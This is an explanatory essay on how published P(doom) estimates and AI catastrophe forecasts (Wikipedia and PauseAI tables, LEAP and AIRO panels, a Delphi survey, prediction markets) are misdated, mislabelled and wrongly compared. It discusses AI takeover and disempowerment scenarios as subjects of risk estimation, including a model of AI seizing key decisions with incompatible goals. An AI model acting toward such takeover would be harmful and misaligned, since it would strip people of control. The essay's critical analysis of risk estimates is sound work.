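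Shane Legg's entry, "c. 5–50%", is dated 23 May 2025, but Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave this answer in an interview published in May 2011. The date in the table matches the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the page, so somebody apparently copied the wrong date from the reference.

The interviewer had asked Legg for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between this happening within a year of human-level AI and within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

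Legg named two numbers to show how little anyone knew, but the table presented them as the ends of a range. His answer also depends heavily on the time horizon. Anyone who took P(doom) to mean extinction at any time in the future, caused partly by technology, could have quoted the same reply as evidence that Legg thinks doom is likely.

The table lists "over 0%" for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. That range excludes so little that even Yann LeCun, one of the best-known skeptics, could agree with it, though he is listed at "under 0.01%". The footnotes are more informative: Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully". Neither man gave a number in these remarks, so the column would be more accurate if it left their entries blank.

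LeCun's entry in the table is less than 0.01%, and a footnote describes the risk as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Toby Ord, a philosopher whose AI estimate is also in the table, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million per century. By Ord's estimate, LeCun's comparison would mean less than 0.0001%, a hundred times lower than the limit in the table. LeCun probably didn't mean either the number or the comparison to be exact.

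### What each person took for granted

The table lists 50% for Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and 20% for Yoshua Bengio. Irving's estimate assumes that superintelligence is created, while Bengio's allows for the possibility that AI doesn't advance far enough to cause a catastrophe. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Irving is two and a half times as worried.

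Bengio said in July 2023 that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His footnote mentions two of the inputs, a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second input assumes the first, the two multiply to more than 25%, so Bengio must have included at least one more consideration, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails. His figure also covers people who misuse AI, so it is broader than a figure for AI takeover alone.

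The condition matters less for Irving than it would for many others. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so removing the condition might not lower his estimate much. But someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist could accept his 50% and still consider the danger remote.

Irving adds in a footnote that the 50% reflects his personal uncertainty. Axios similarly says that for people in AI laboratories, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such numbers still have meaning, since a person who has no idea which way something will go may reasonably answer 50%, but readers should expect them to change a lot as evidence comes in.

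The estimate from Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, rests on a different assumption, that AI development might be paused. In a note beside his name, "the remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", so his estimate must be 40%. That is presumably much lower than the risk he would expect without a pause.

Differences in the outcome and deadline can also hide agreement. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has 12% in the Wikipedia table. In the cited interview, he also gave at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, according to a viewer who discussed it online. The viewer's own P(doom) was 60%, but he put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10%. The two would be 48 points apart in a table of P(doom), even though they almost agree on the chance of extinction by 2050.

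### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2018 Turing Award jointly, has two figures in the table, both from June 2024. His "independent impression," based only on his own judgment, is over 50%. His "all-things-considered" figure, which also takes into account that other well-informed people are less worried, is 10–20%.

Both of Hinton's estimates are honest, and the lower one, which takes his colleagues' views into account, may well be the better forecast. But a table that lists the lower one beside his colleagues' estimates counts their views twice, once in their own rows and once through their influence on him. It also makes the field look more united. If two researchers privately put the risk at 60% and 20%, and each moves halfway toward their average of 40%, they will report 50% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, although neither has changed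 their mind about any argument.

Labeling Hinton's figures is better than printing only one of them, but every other row should also be checked for the kind of estimate it gives. Most other people in the table have only one figure, and nothing shows which kind it is.

PauseAI handles Hinton differently, noting that he recently said "kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. The 50% left for other outcomes could include disappointing futures that few people would call doom. This note seems to have influenced an economics paper.

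### The same fault in research papers

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese asked "How likely is ASI to cause an existential catastrophe?", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He answered with 18% from a 2014 expert survey, 5% from a 2016 survey and Ord's 10% for the 21st century. None of these estimates is conditional on ASI being developed.

The 18% estimate is conditional on human-level machines, which can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence was a later step in that survey, and respondents gave it only a 10% chance of following within two years. The 5% estimate is conditional on AI that outperforms human workers at every task, as in the later AI Impacts surveys. Both conditions are weaker than the one in McAleese's question.

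The gap between 18% and 5% also looks more significant than it is. McAleese described the 18% as an average and the 5% as the median expert's answer. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a single set of answers about extremely bad outcomes had a mean of 14% and a median of 5%, so respondents to the two surveys in the list could have held nearly the same opinions.

AI Impacts, whose list describes each estimate in full, records Ord's 10% as the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. This estimate doesn't assume that superintelligence arrives. A separate row gives Ord's answer to a question much closer to McAleese's. He saw a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than us is created this century.

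Ord's 10% and 20% estimates suggest that he thought such AI was about as likely as not to arrive this century, though this inference is rough because the two events differ slightly. McAleese considered 10% reasonable on the assumption that superintelligence is highly likely to be created this century. On that assumption, Ord's figures would give an estimate closer to 20%.

The mistake does limited damage to the rest of McAleese's argument. He estimated the risk if superintelligence were created in 2022, before much safety work had been done, and reasoned that it must lie between 10% and 90%. Ord's 10% is a safe lower limit but unnecessarily low. McAleese settled on 50% and assumed that each year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. He compared that reduction with the risk from natural disasters, about 0.0001% a year. If he had started from 20% and spread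 the reduction over the same 50 years, a year of research would still have removed 0.4 points, or 4,000 times the annual natural risk.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner relied more heavily on a list in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their four component probabilities are:

- p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives within a set period.
- p₂, the chance that it then takes over the important decisions.
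- p₃, the chance that an AI which has taken over has goals incompatible with human flourishing.
- p₄, the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first later goes wrong and can't be corrected.

P(doom) is then p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄). Growiec and Prettner took nine figures from PauseAI's list and chose component values that roughly reproduce each one. For Hinton, they set p₁ through p₄ to 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 48%, close to the 50% they had entered for him.

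That 50% apparently comes from PauseAI's "kinda 50-50" note. In a May 2026 copy of the list, Hinton was seven places below Christiano, too low for someone whose main figure was 50%. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario for Hinton, an AI takeover ends in doom 76% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). If they had instead used a P(doom) of 15%, the middle of the 10–20% range from Wikipedia, and kept the same p₁ and p₂, a takeover would end in doom only 24% of the time, and Hinton would appear to expect it to go well rather than badly.

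Bengio's 20% also covers more than the model it is matched to. It includes misuse, while Growiec and Prettner's model covers only AI takeover and, they state, leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. The model's figure for him should therefore be below 20%, but they matched the full 20% by setting all four components to 0.5, a scenario they call "Radically Agnostic". They also knew of no expert estimates of the components, but Bengio had already estimated something close to p₁ when he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade.

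The paper changes the meaning of several numbers in its text. It says Legg "quotes 5-50%", in the present tense, although the interview took place fifteen years earlier. It includes Altman among industry leaders with estimates of "about 10-25%", although the Wikipedia table has no such number for him. It gives LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%" on one page and "< 0.01%" on the next. It presents Ord's figure for all existential risks together, one in six, as the probability of human extinction by 2100, although an earlier footnote correctly explains that existential risks in Ord's sense include futures in which humans survive.

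Growiec and Prettner say P(doom) typically means human extinction within the 21st century, but their equation also counts permanent disempowerment as doom. PauseAI's list comes with a warning about definitions and time horizons, so its estimates should not have been read as sharing a single definition and horizon.

The paper calls the components rough guesses and asks readers not to attribute them to the people named. This caveat covers the p₃ of 0.4 in Hinton's scenario, but not the 50%, which the paper presents as his estimate. The paper also notes that scenarios with the same P(doom) can lead to very different economic outcomes, so it is risky to label a scenario with a person's name when only the total came from that person.

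Growiec and Prettner's main argument depends much less on the list. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, and decline to predict P(doom). The answer depends on assumptions about growth, discounting and risk aversion, so changing Hinton's entry to 15% would not affect it. The list would matter more for their other question, how much the planner would pay to eliminate the risk, if a reader took one of the table's totals as the starting point.

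Wikipedia's article on P(doom) now cites the published version of this paper for its economic conclusion that even small risks justify large investments in safety. But a reader who follows the reference will find individuals' estimates in an economics journal and may take them for independent confirmation of the table.

### What the lists are good for

Even without comparable figures, both lists show that many people who helped build modern AI, not only outsiders, think it could go terribly wrong. Even Legg's lower figure was a 5% chance of extinction within about a year of badly made human-level AI. Christiano, Bengio and Hinton all gave substantial probabilities to terrible outcomes, though not to the same ones.

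A joint statement can establish the same thing without mixing definitions, because all its signatories endorse the same words. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* names the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Google's former research director Peter Norvig and many other signatories of a sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The page is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. A footnote expresses concern about assigning a P(doom) at all, although Yudkowsky's own figure is among the highest in both lists.

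A signed statement doesn't show how likely its signatories think extinction is. A list of estimates at least distinguishes people who consider the danger remote from those who consider it probable. Such lists are most useful when the differences are very large. Yudkowsky's "over 95%" and LeCun's "under 0.01%" are different opinions on any plausible reading, but it isn't safe to draw conclusions from the difference between 20% and 50%.

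The lists can't show what experts in general think, because they include only people who named a number in public and were noticed by an editor. Yampolskiy posted his 99.999999% in a tweet that linked to PauseAI's list. Elsewhere he had said 99.9%, and the Wikipedia table gives both as a range. The first number implies a one in 100 million chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second a one in a thousand chance, which is 100,000 times higher. Switching between them would barely change an average of the column, while Karnofsky's range would be counted as 50%.

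In the November 2026 version of the Wikipedia table, 13 of the 39 entries had a footnote. Eight of those footnotes gave at least part of the outcome, horizon or condition, and the other five contained a quotation, a comparison or an earlier figure. Only four of the 13 gave a deadline for the catastrophe. The reference to Christiano's own breakdown has a retrieval date of 7 October 2026, so an editor probably added that footnote more than three years after the headline.

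Readers who check the table's footnotes can now find out what Christiano and Karnofsky meant. But footnotes tend to get lost when somebody copies the figures, as the notes in PauseAI's list did. They also can't fix an entry like "10–90%" or "over 0%", because the person never gave an estimate.

Tables work better when they include the missing information. AI Impacts describes the event for each estimate, including any date or condition, and uses two rows when a person answered two questions. In its list, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and acts strategically at more than 10%, and Soares puts it at 77%. These estimates are for the same event, though "more than 10%" leaves the size of the gap between them unclear.

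## Researchers' statements set against forecasting panels

Writers also compare individuals' estimates with the medians of forecasting panels, where many people answer one carefully defined question. They did this often in September 2026, after a resignation at the AI company Anthropic brought P(doom) to a mass audience. One comparison, between an Anthropic researcher and an expert panel, shows a real disagreement. Another compares Anthropic's chief executive with the same panel, but it depends on a figure whose meaning changed as people repeated it.

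### The posts and the interview

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In the post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that can improve itself. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views within about a day.

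Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a second post he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging once AI systems start to build better ones.

Hubinger's figure is more complete than most. It covers the death of all humans by around September 2036. He stated no condition, so the figure should allow for the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive by then. Only its size is vague, since "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. His colleague Samuel Marks was less specific and gave no number. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

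The next day, presenter Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC program Newsnight. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that she asked him whether the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was "greater than 10%". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called an estimate as low as 1% "very foolish" and said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

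Derbyshire supplied both the number and the deadline. Hinton accepted 10%, slightly less than the "greater than 10%" she had asked about. When she repeated his answer to check it, she left out the ten years, and he said yes. Still, the deadline seems to match his views. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, quotes him as saying he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

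In October Hinton told the Guardian there was a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). This fits his BBC answer only if he expects at least half of the danger in the first ten years. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said you wouldn't get in a car if you heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The article's headline still gives 10–20% as the probability of extinction, without mentioning that Hinton declined to call it a prediction.

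We can still learn something from a number chosen to convey seriousness. Hinton, for example, rejected 1%. But the difference between his 10% and 20% means very little.

### Whose 10%, and by when

L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, wrote that Coxon was convinced there was a 10% probability of AI killing all humans within ten years. Neither Coxon's post nor the remarks to CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* contain a percentage. The number and the deadline come from Hubinger, who put the probability at "more than" 10%. 凤凰网 made the same mistake in its September report. The mistake is easy to make because Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon and gave his own estimate in the next sentence.

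Coxon and Hubinger also had different deadlines. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, a Turkish report, turned Coxon's "end of the decade" into ten years. Its headline puts the probability of AI being able to kill all humans at more than 10% without naming a deadline or the person who gave the estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) made the opposite change. Its opening sentence has all three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

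If the annual hazard is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think the hazard is constant, because he is worried about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so his own figure for 2030 could be well below 4%. Combining his percentage with Coxon's deadline would make him sound far more alarmed than he is.

The headline of Forlini's Fortune article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), presents a belief that Coxon ascribed to AI developers as his own claim. This distortion is smaller because Coxon evidently shares the fear, and told WIRED that a catastrophic outcome was possible in the next few years if alignment fails. But "could" only means that he thinks it possible, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could say the same.

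Other outlets attributed Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic or its researchers. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), written by the news agency AFP, correctly reports that Hubinger "estimated that risk at more than 10 percent", but the summary above the article has him saying that Anthropic estimates the risk. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) says that "Anthropic researchers" put the odds in the double digits, although the only number it quotes is Hubinger's. His wording makes the mistake easy, since he wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" about the probability.

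Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, was more careful and said the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's. Anthropic declined to comment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. In an August assessment, the company had described two risks as low, though with less confidence than before. One was that its models would go astray and exploit a powerful organization's systems, and the other was that automated AI research would lead to a catastrophe. An employee can accept that assessment of Anthropic's models and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, because the 10% includes the risk from systems that nobody has built.

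Some articles list Hubinger's figure alongside others. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's "greater than 10%", a 10–25% range from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", that the default path isn't safe. None of the numbers is a probability of that claim, though all four men would probably accept it. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are for everyone dying within a decade, while the article itself says that Amodei's range is for civilizational catastrophe. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superhuman AI with present methods.

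Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. It then listed estimates from Roman Yampolskiy, Elon Musk, Amodei and Hinton without saying which meaning each had in mind, so the warning was of little use.

### Amodei's 25% and the expert panel

Three days after Coxon's post, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, launched a website of forecasts about AI risk. Its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), opens by saying that forecasts of catastrophic risk from AI "vary wildly". As evidence, it credits Amodei with a 25% estimate for human extinction "within the next few decades" and contrasts this with experts' forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe, which are 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for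 2050.

The link for Amodei's estimate leads to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reports an interview at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his P(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He doesn't mention extinction or any deadline in the article.

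The word "extinction" probably comes from Axios, which explained P(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". But in a post on X, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Axios wrote that VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar took the answer to include threats to societal systems and badly misused AI. The Axios article does not contain the phrase "within the next few decades".

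The expert figures come from the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying within that period. The question was about catastrophes that AI directly causes.

| | Amodei, in the institute's announcement | Amodei, in the Axios article | LEAP experts |
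|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction | Things go "really, really badly" | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI |
| Deadline | The next few decades | Not given | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Condition | Not given | Not given | None |
| Kind of figure | One person's estimate | One person's estimate | Median of a panel |
| Probability | 25% | 25% | 0.3%, 2% or 5% |

The institute's version makes the disagreement look certain. The panel's event, the death of a tenth of humanity, includes extinction, so a person who gives extinction a 25% chance within a few decades must give the panel's event about 25% or more. The median expert gave it 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Whichever date is closer to "the next few decades", the two views would differ by at least a factor of five, however the terms were read.

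Amodei's words are compatible with the median expert's 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Someone who accepts that forecast could also see a 20% chance that most people survive but live permanently under the control of AI, or of a dictator whom AI has made impossible to remove. That person could truthfully tell an interviewer that there is a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. Amodei's two figures also add up to 100%, so if we take them literally, the 25% includes every future that isn't extremely good.

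Hubinger may well be more worried than the median expert. One reason to think so is that he said in his second post that Anthropic had found AI was contributing to its own improvement faster than expected, and the panel's estimates depend strongly on the speed of progress. LEAP also asked its experts about a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

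| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If Amodei expects rapid progress, his 25% estimate is better compared with the panel's 5% and 10% than with its 2%. Even then, it is unclear how much of his 25% involves mass death.

One panel's estimates can seem inconsistent if the event is described vaguely. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, which the institute called a major harm event. If a journalist called both this event and the one they gave a 2% chance "AI catastrophes", the same experts would appear to give estimates that differ by a factor of 31, more than the factor of 12 between Amodei's 25% and their 2%.

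### Hubinger's figure and the panels

In the week after the posts, Bloomberg published an article that gave Hubinger's figure and then LEAP's. The Greek site Insider.gr reported on the article in some detail. Bloomberg asked whether we will all die because of AI and answered that nobody knows, but probably not, although the odds are still worryingly high. It then gave the median forecasts of LEAP's experts and superforecasters (forecasters selected for accuracy on short-range questions) for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and explained that the event being forecast was the death of at least 10% of the world's population.

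This comparison holds up well. If all humans died within the next decade, then in at least one five-year half of that decade, more than 10% of the people alive when that half began would die, so the event would count under LEAP's definition. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must therefore give LEAP's event a probability of more than 10% by 2036, and at least as much by 2050. The median expert gave it 2% by 2050. Because LEAP's event is also broader and its deadline later, Hubinger and the median expert disagree by, if anything, more than a direct comparison of their figures suggests.

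A median of 2% doesn't show how many of the experts gave 10% or more, so some may agree with Hubinger. The experts also come from different fields. For an earlier survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The other 157, more than half, were economists or staff at policy think tanks. Hubinger works on the danger in question for a living. He may understand it better than they do, or people who find it alarming may be more likely to choose his job.

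Different expectations about the speed of progress probably explain some of the gap. But even when the experts assumed rapid progress, they gave only 5% by 2050, half of Hubinger's minimum for a narrower event in less time. The rapid scenario doesn't specify superintelligence, which is what he fears, so the estimates might be closer if the question specified it.

Bloomberg's question about everyone dying was narrower than LEAP's, so 2% by 2050 is only an upper limit on the median expert's estimate for extinction. A reader who takes 2% as the answer to Bloomberg's question will overestimate how likely the panel thinks extinction is.

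Bloomberg also wrote that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the forecasts, whereas the institute reported a roughly fivefold increase in its own summary. Both descriptions fit the medians for 2050 and 2100. Bloomberg compared rapid progress with no assumption about its pace (5% against 2% for 2050, and 10% against 5% for 2100), and the institute compared it with slow progress (5% against 1%, and 10% against 2%). Neither description fits the 2030 figure, which rapid progress raises about threefold on the first comparison and about twelvefold on the second.

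Tim Harford, in the Financial Times of 23 September, set Hubinger's figure beside numbers from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website the Forecasting Research Institute had launched that month. Harford makes clear that AIRO's forecasters are language models, but a reader who sees only the institute's name and the numbers could easily assume they came from another panel of people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The forecast is the median of the four answers, which is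 the average of the middle two. The models make new forecasts every week.

| AI causes a catastrophe that kills about 10% of humanity | LEAP experts | LEAP superforecasters | AIRO's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 12.3% |

Harford wrote that these AI forecasters do not foresee "our imminent demise", and put their estimates at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The figure for 2050 in the announcement was 6%. A weekly update may have lowered it by the time he looked, though the 8.5% he gave for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 matches the launch figure.

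Hubinger's "over 10%" contradicts the 2050 figure, whether that is 5% or 6%, because the 2050 figure is lower despite covering a longer period. It doesn't contradict the 2030 figure of "less than 0.5%", even though the gap is larger, because his deadline is about six years later and he could expect nearly all of the danger to fall in those six years.

The institute reports that in July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. That is a good reason to take language models' forecasts seriously on questions like those in the test, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050 against what happened. The four models' forecasts ranged widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and all four models come from the two companies that Coxon accused. The models' searches can turn up LEAP's results and the news about Hubinger, so their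 forecasts aren't independent of the human ones.

The wording of the question also matters when language models make the forecasts. Kauk's models gave a median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline, so AIRO's 6% for mass death by 2050 neither confirms nor contradicts it. When each model assumed faster progress, with scores on the capabilities index reaching the upper quarter of its expectations by March 2027, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

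Harford doubted that exchanging P(doom) estimates helps anybody discuss how to regulate AI. He also pointed out that AIRO has an advantage over a lone estimate like Hubinger's because it includes forecasts of much smaller losses. People can check those forecasts as the years pass, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger losses.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm "that could kill millions". That number was far higher than any of the panels' and came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

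The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability for the period to late 2030 among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations add no further AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic ones.

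A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Harms without deaths or a dollar figure could also count, and the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, includes a global breakdown of truth and trust, a global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if no further safeguards were added. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and the centralization of power at 18%. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm as well as inequality and unemployment, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

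Adding these figures would not give the total risk of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The 21.5% also shouldn't be read as a forecast of deaths. The study warns that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify, and that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe. It suggests that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose a level that didn't fit.

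Axios reported the full definition, but only after an opening that mentioned deaths alone. A reader who stopped there would miss financial loss, the most ordinary way to meet the definition. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's experts, assuming rapid AI progress, gave a one-in-four chance that the figure for 2031 will be $93 billion or more. AI would not cause all of those losses, but the forecast shows that a $100 billion loss is well within what forecasters consider possible.

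LEAP's question about major harm events used the same $100 billion threshold, so it offers a rough check on the Delphi results. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2031. The 25% apparently assumes that the event happens at some point, in which case the overall chance by 2031 is about 15% (0.62 × 0.25). This is in the same range as the Delphi results, although LEAP also counted events with as few as 50 deaths, and the Delphi figures are means, not medians. The same LEAP experts gave only a 0.3% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030. So the two groups may hold much the same views, even though headlines cite "one in five" for one and "0.3%" for the other.

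IDM, an Australian trade publication, set the Delphi results beside a forecast of a still narrower event. It reported that 18 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, a level it noted many risk frameworks would consider intolerable. It then added that an earlier forecasting tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. Both estimates could be right, because catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. Readers who take them to be about the same event could conclude that one group must be badly wrong, since the century includes the five years to 2030.

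Extinction means about 8,000 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold of one million, and a catastrophe in the study need not involve any deaths. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cost more than $100 billion by 2030. She expects nearly everyone to survive such attacks, and she gives extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100. Her estimates are consistent, and she could have given one in each study.

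## Prediction-market prices read as extinction probabilities

Prediction-market prices are among the least informative measures of extinction risk, because nobody who bets on extinction can collect. They can look like the most trustworthy kind of figure because traders, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong.

### How a price comes to resemble a probability

A yes/no contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date. As Dazed explains, traders bet against each other, not against a bookmaker, and the platform earns trading fees. Each "yes" has a matching "no" that pays if the event doesn't happen, so the two prices add up to about $1. When rumors spread that President Trump was ill, the trading site Kalshi's odds of Vice President JD Vance taking office by the end of the year rose to 15%. A $15 bet would then have paid $100, according to Fortune.

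Suppose "yes" costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance. The contract is worth 30 cents to her on average, so she buys it, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% buys "no" for 80 cents, expects 90 cents back on average, and pushes the price of "yes" down. The price settles where the two sides balance, so it usually falls within the range of the traders' estimates. Both traders are willing to bet because each expects to be paid if they are right.

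When that holds, it makes sense to compare a price with an expert's estimate. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Polymarket, another trading site, put the chance of 2026 becoming the hottest year on record at 34%, and Kalshi put it at 32%. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather put it at 28%. All three figures are for the same event, and everyone involved will be alive to see the result.

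### The missing payout

A "yes" contract on human extinction pays out only if everyone is dead, so no buyer could collect. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 therefore gains nothing by holding the contract until then, even if it costs one cent.

The "no" side does pay, but only after a wait during which the money could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose savings earn 4% a year, and the trading site pays no interest on deposits and charges no fees. A "no" contract that pays 1 in four years is worth at most 1/1.04⁴ = 0.855 today, even to someone who is certain that humanity will survive. At that price, the matching "yes" contract costs 0.145.

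"Yes" can therefore trade at up to about 14.5% without giving traders a financial reason to correct the price. At 10%, for example, "no" costs 0.90 and returns about 2.7% a year, so even a trader who considers extinction impossible would earn more from a savings account.

The ceiling depends heavily on the deadline and on whether deposits earn interest:

| Years until the deadline | Highest uncorrected "yes" price, deposits earn nothing | Highest uncorrected "yes" price, deposits earn 3% |
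|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 9.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 21.5% |
| 74 | 94.5% | 51.1% |

A 2% fee on every payout would raise the four-year ceiling to 16.2%. If there were no fees and deposits earned the full 4%, the ceiling would fall to zero, but the price still wouldn't be a probability. "No" would be a safe investment in every future in which anyone collects, so traders would push the price of "yes" toward zero however likely they thought extinction was.

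A trader's fear of extinction hardly affects what "no" is worth compared with savings. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance knows that if everyone dies, the contract will be worthless, but so will their bank account. The fear might, however, make them prefer to spend the money now rather than save it, and they would then buy "no" only at an even lower price.

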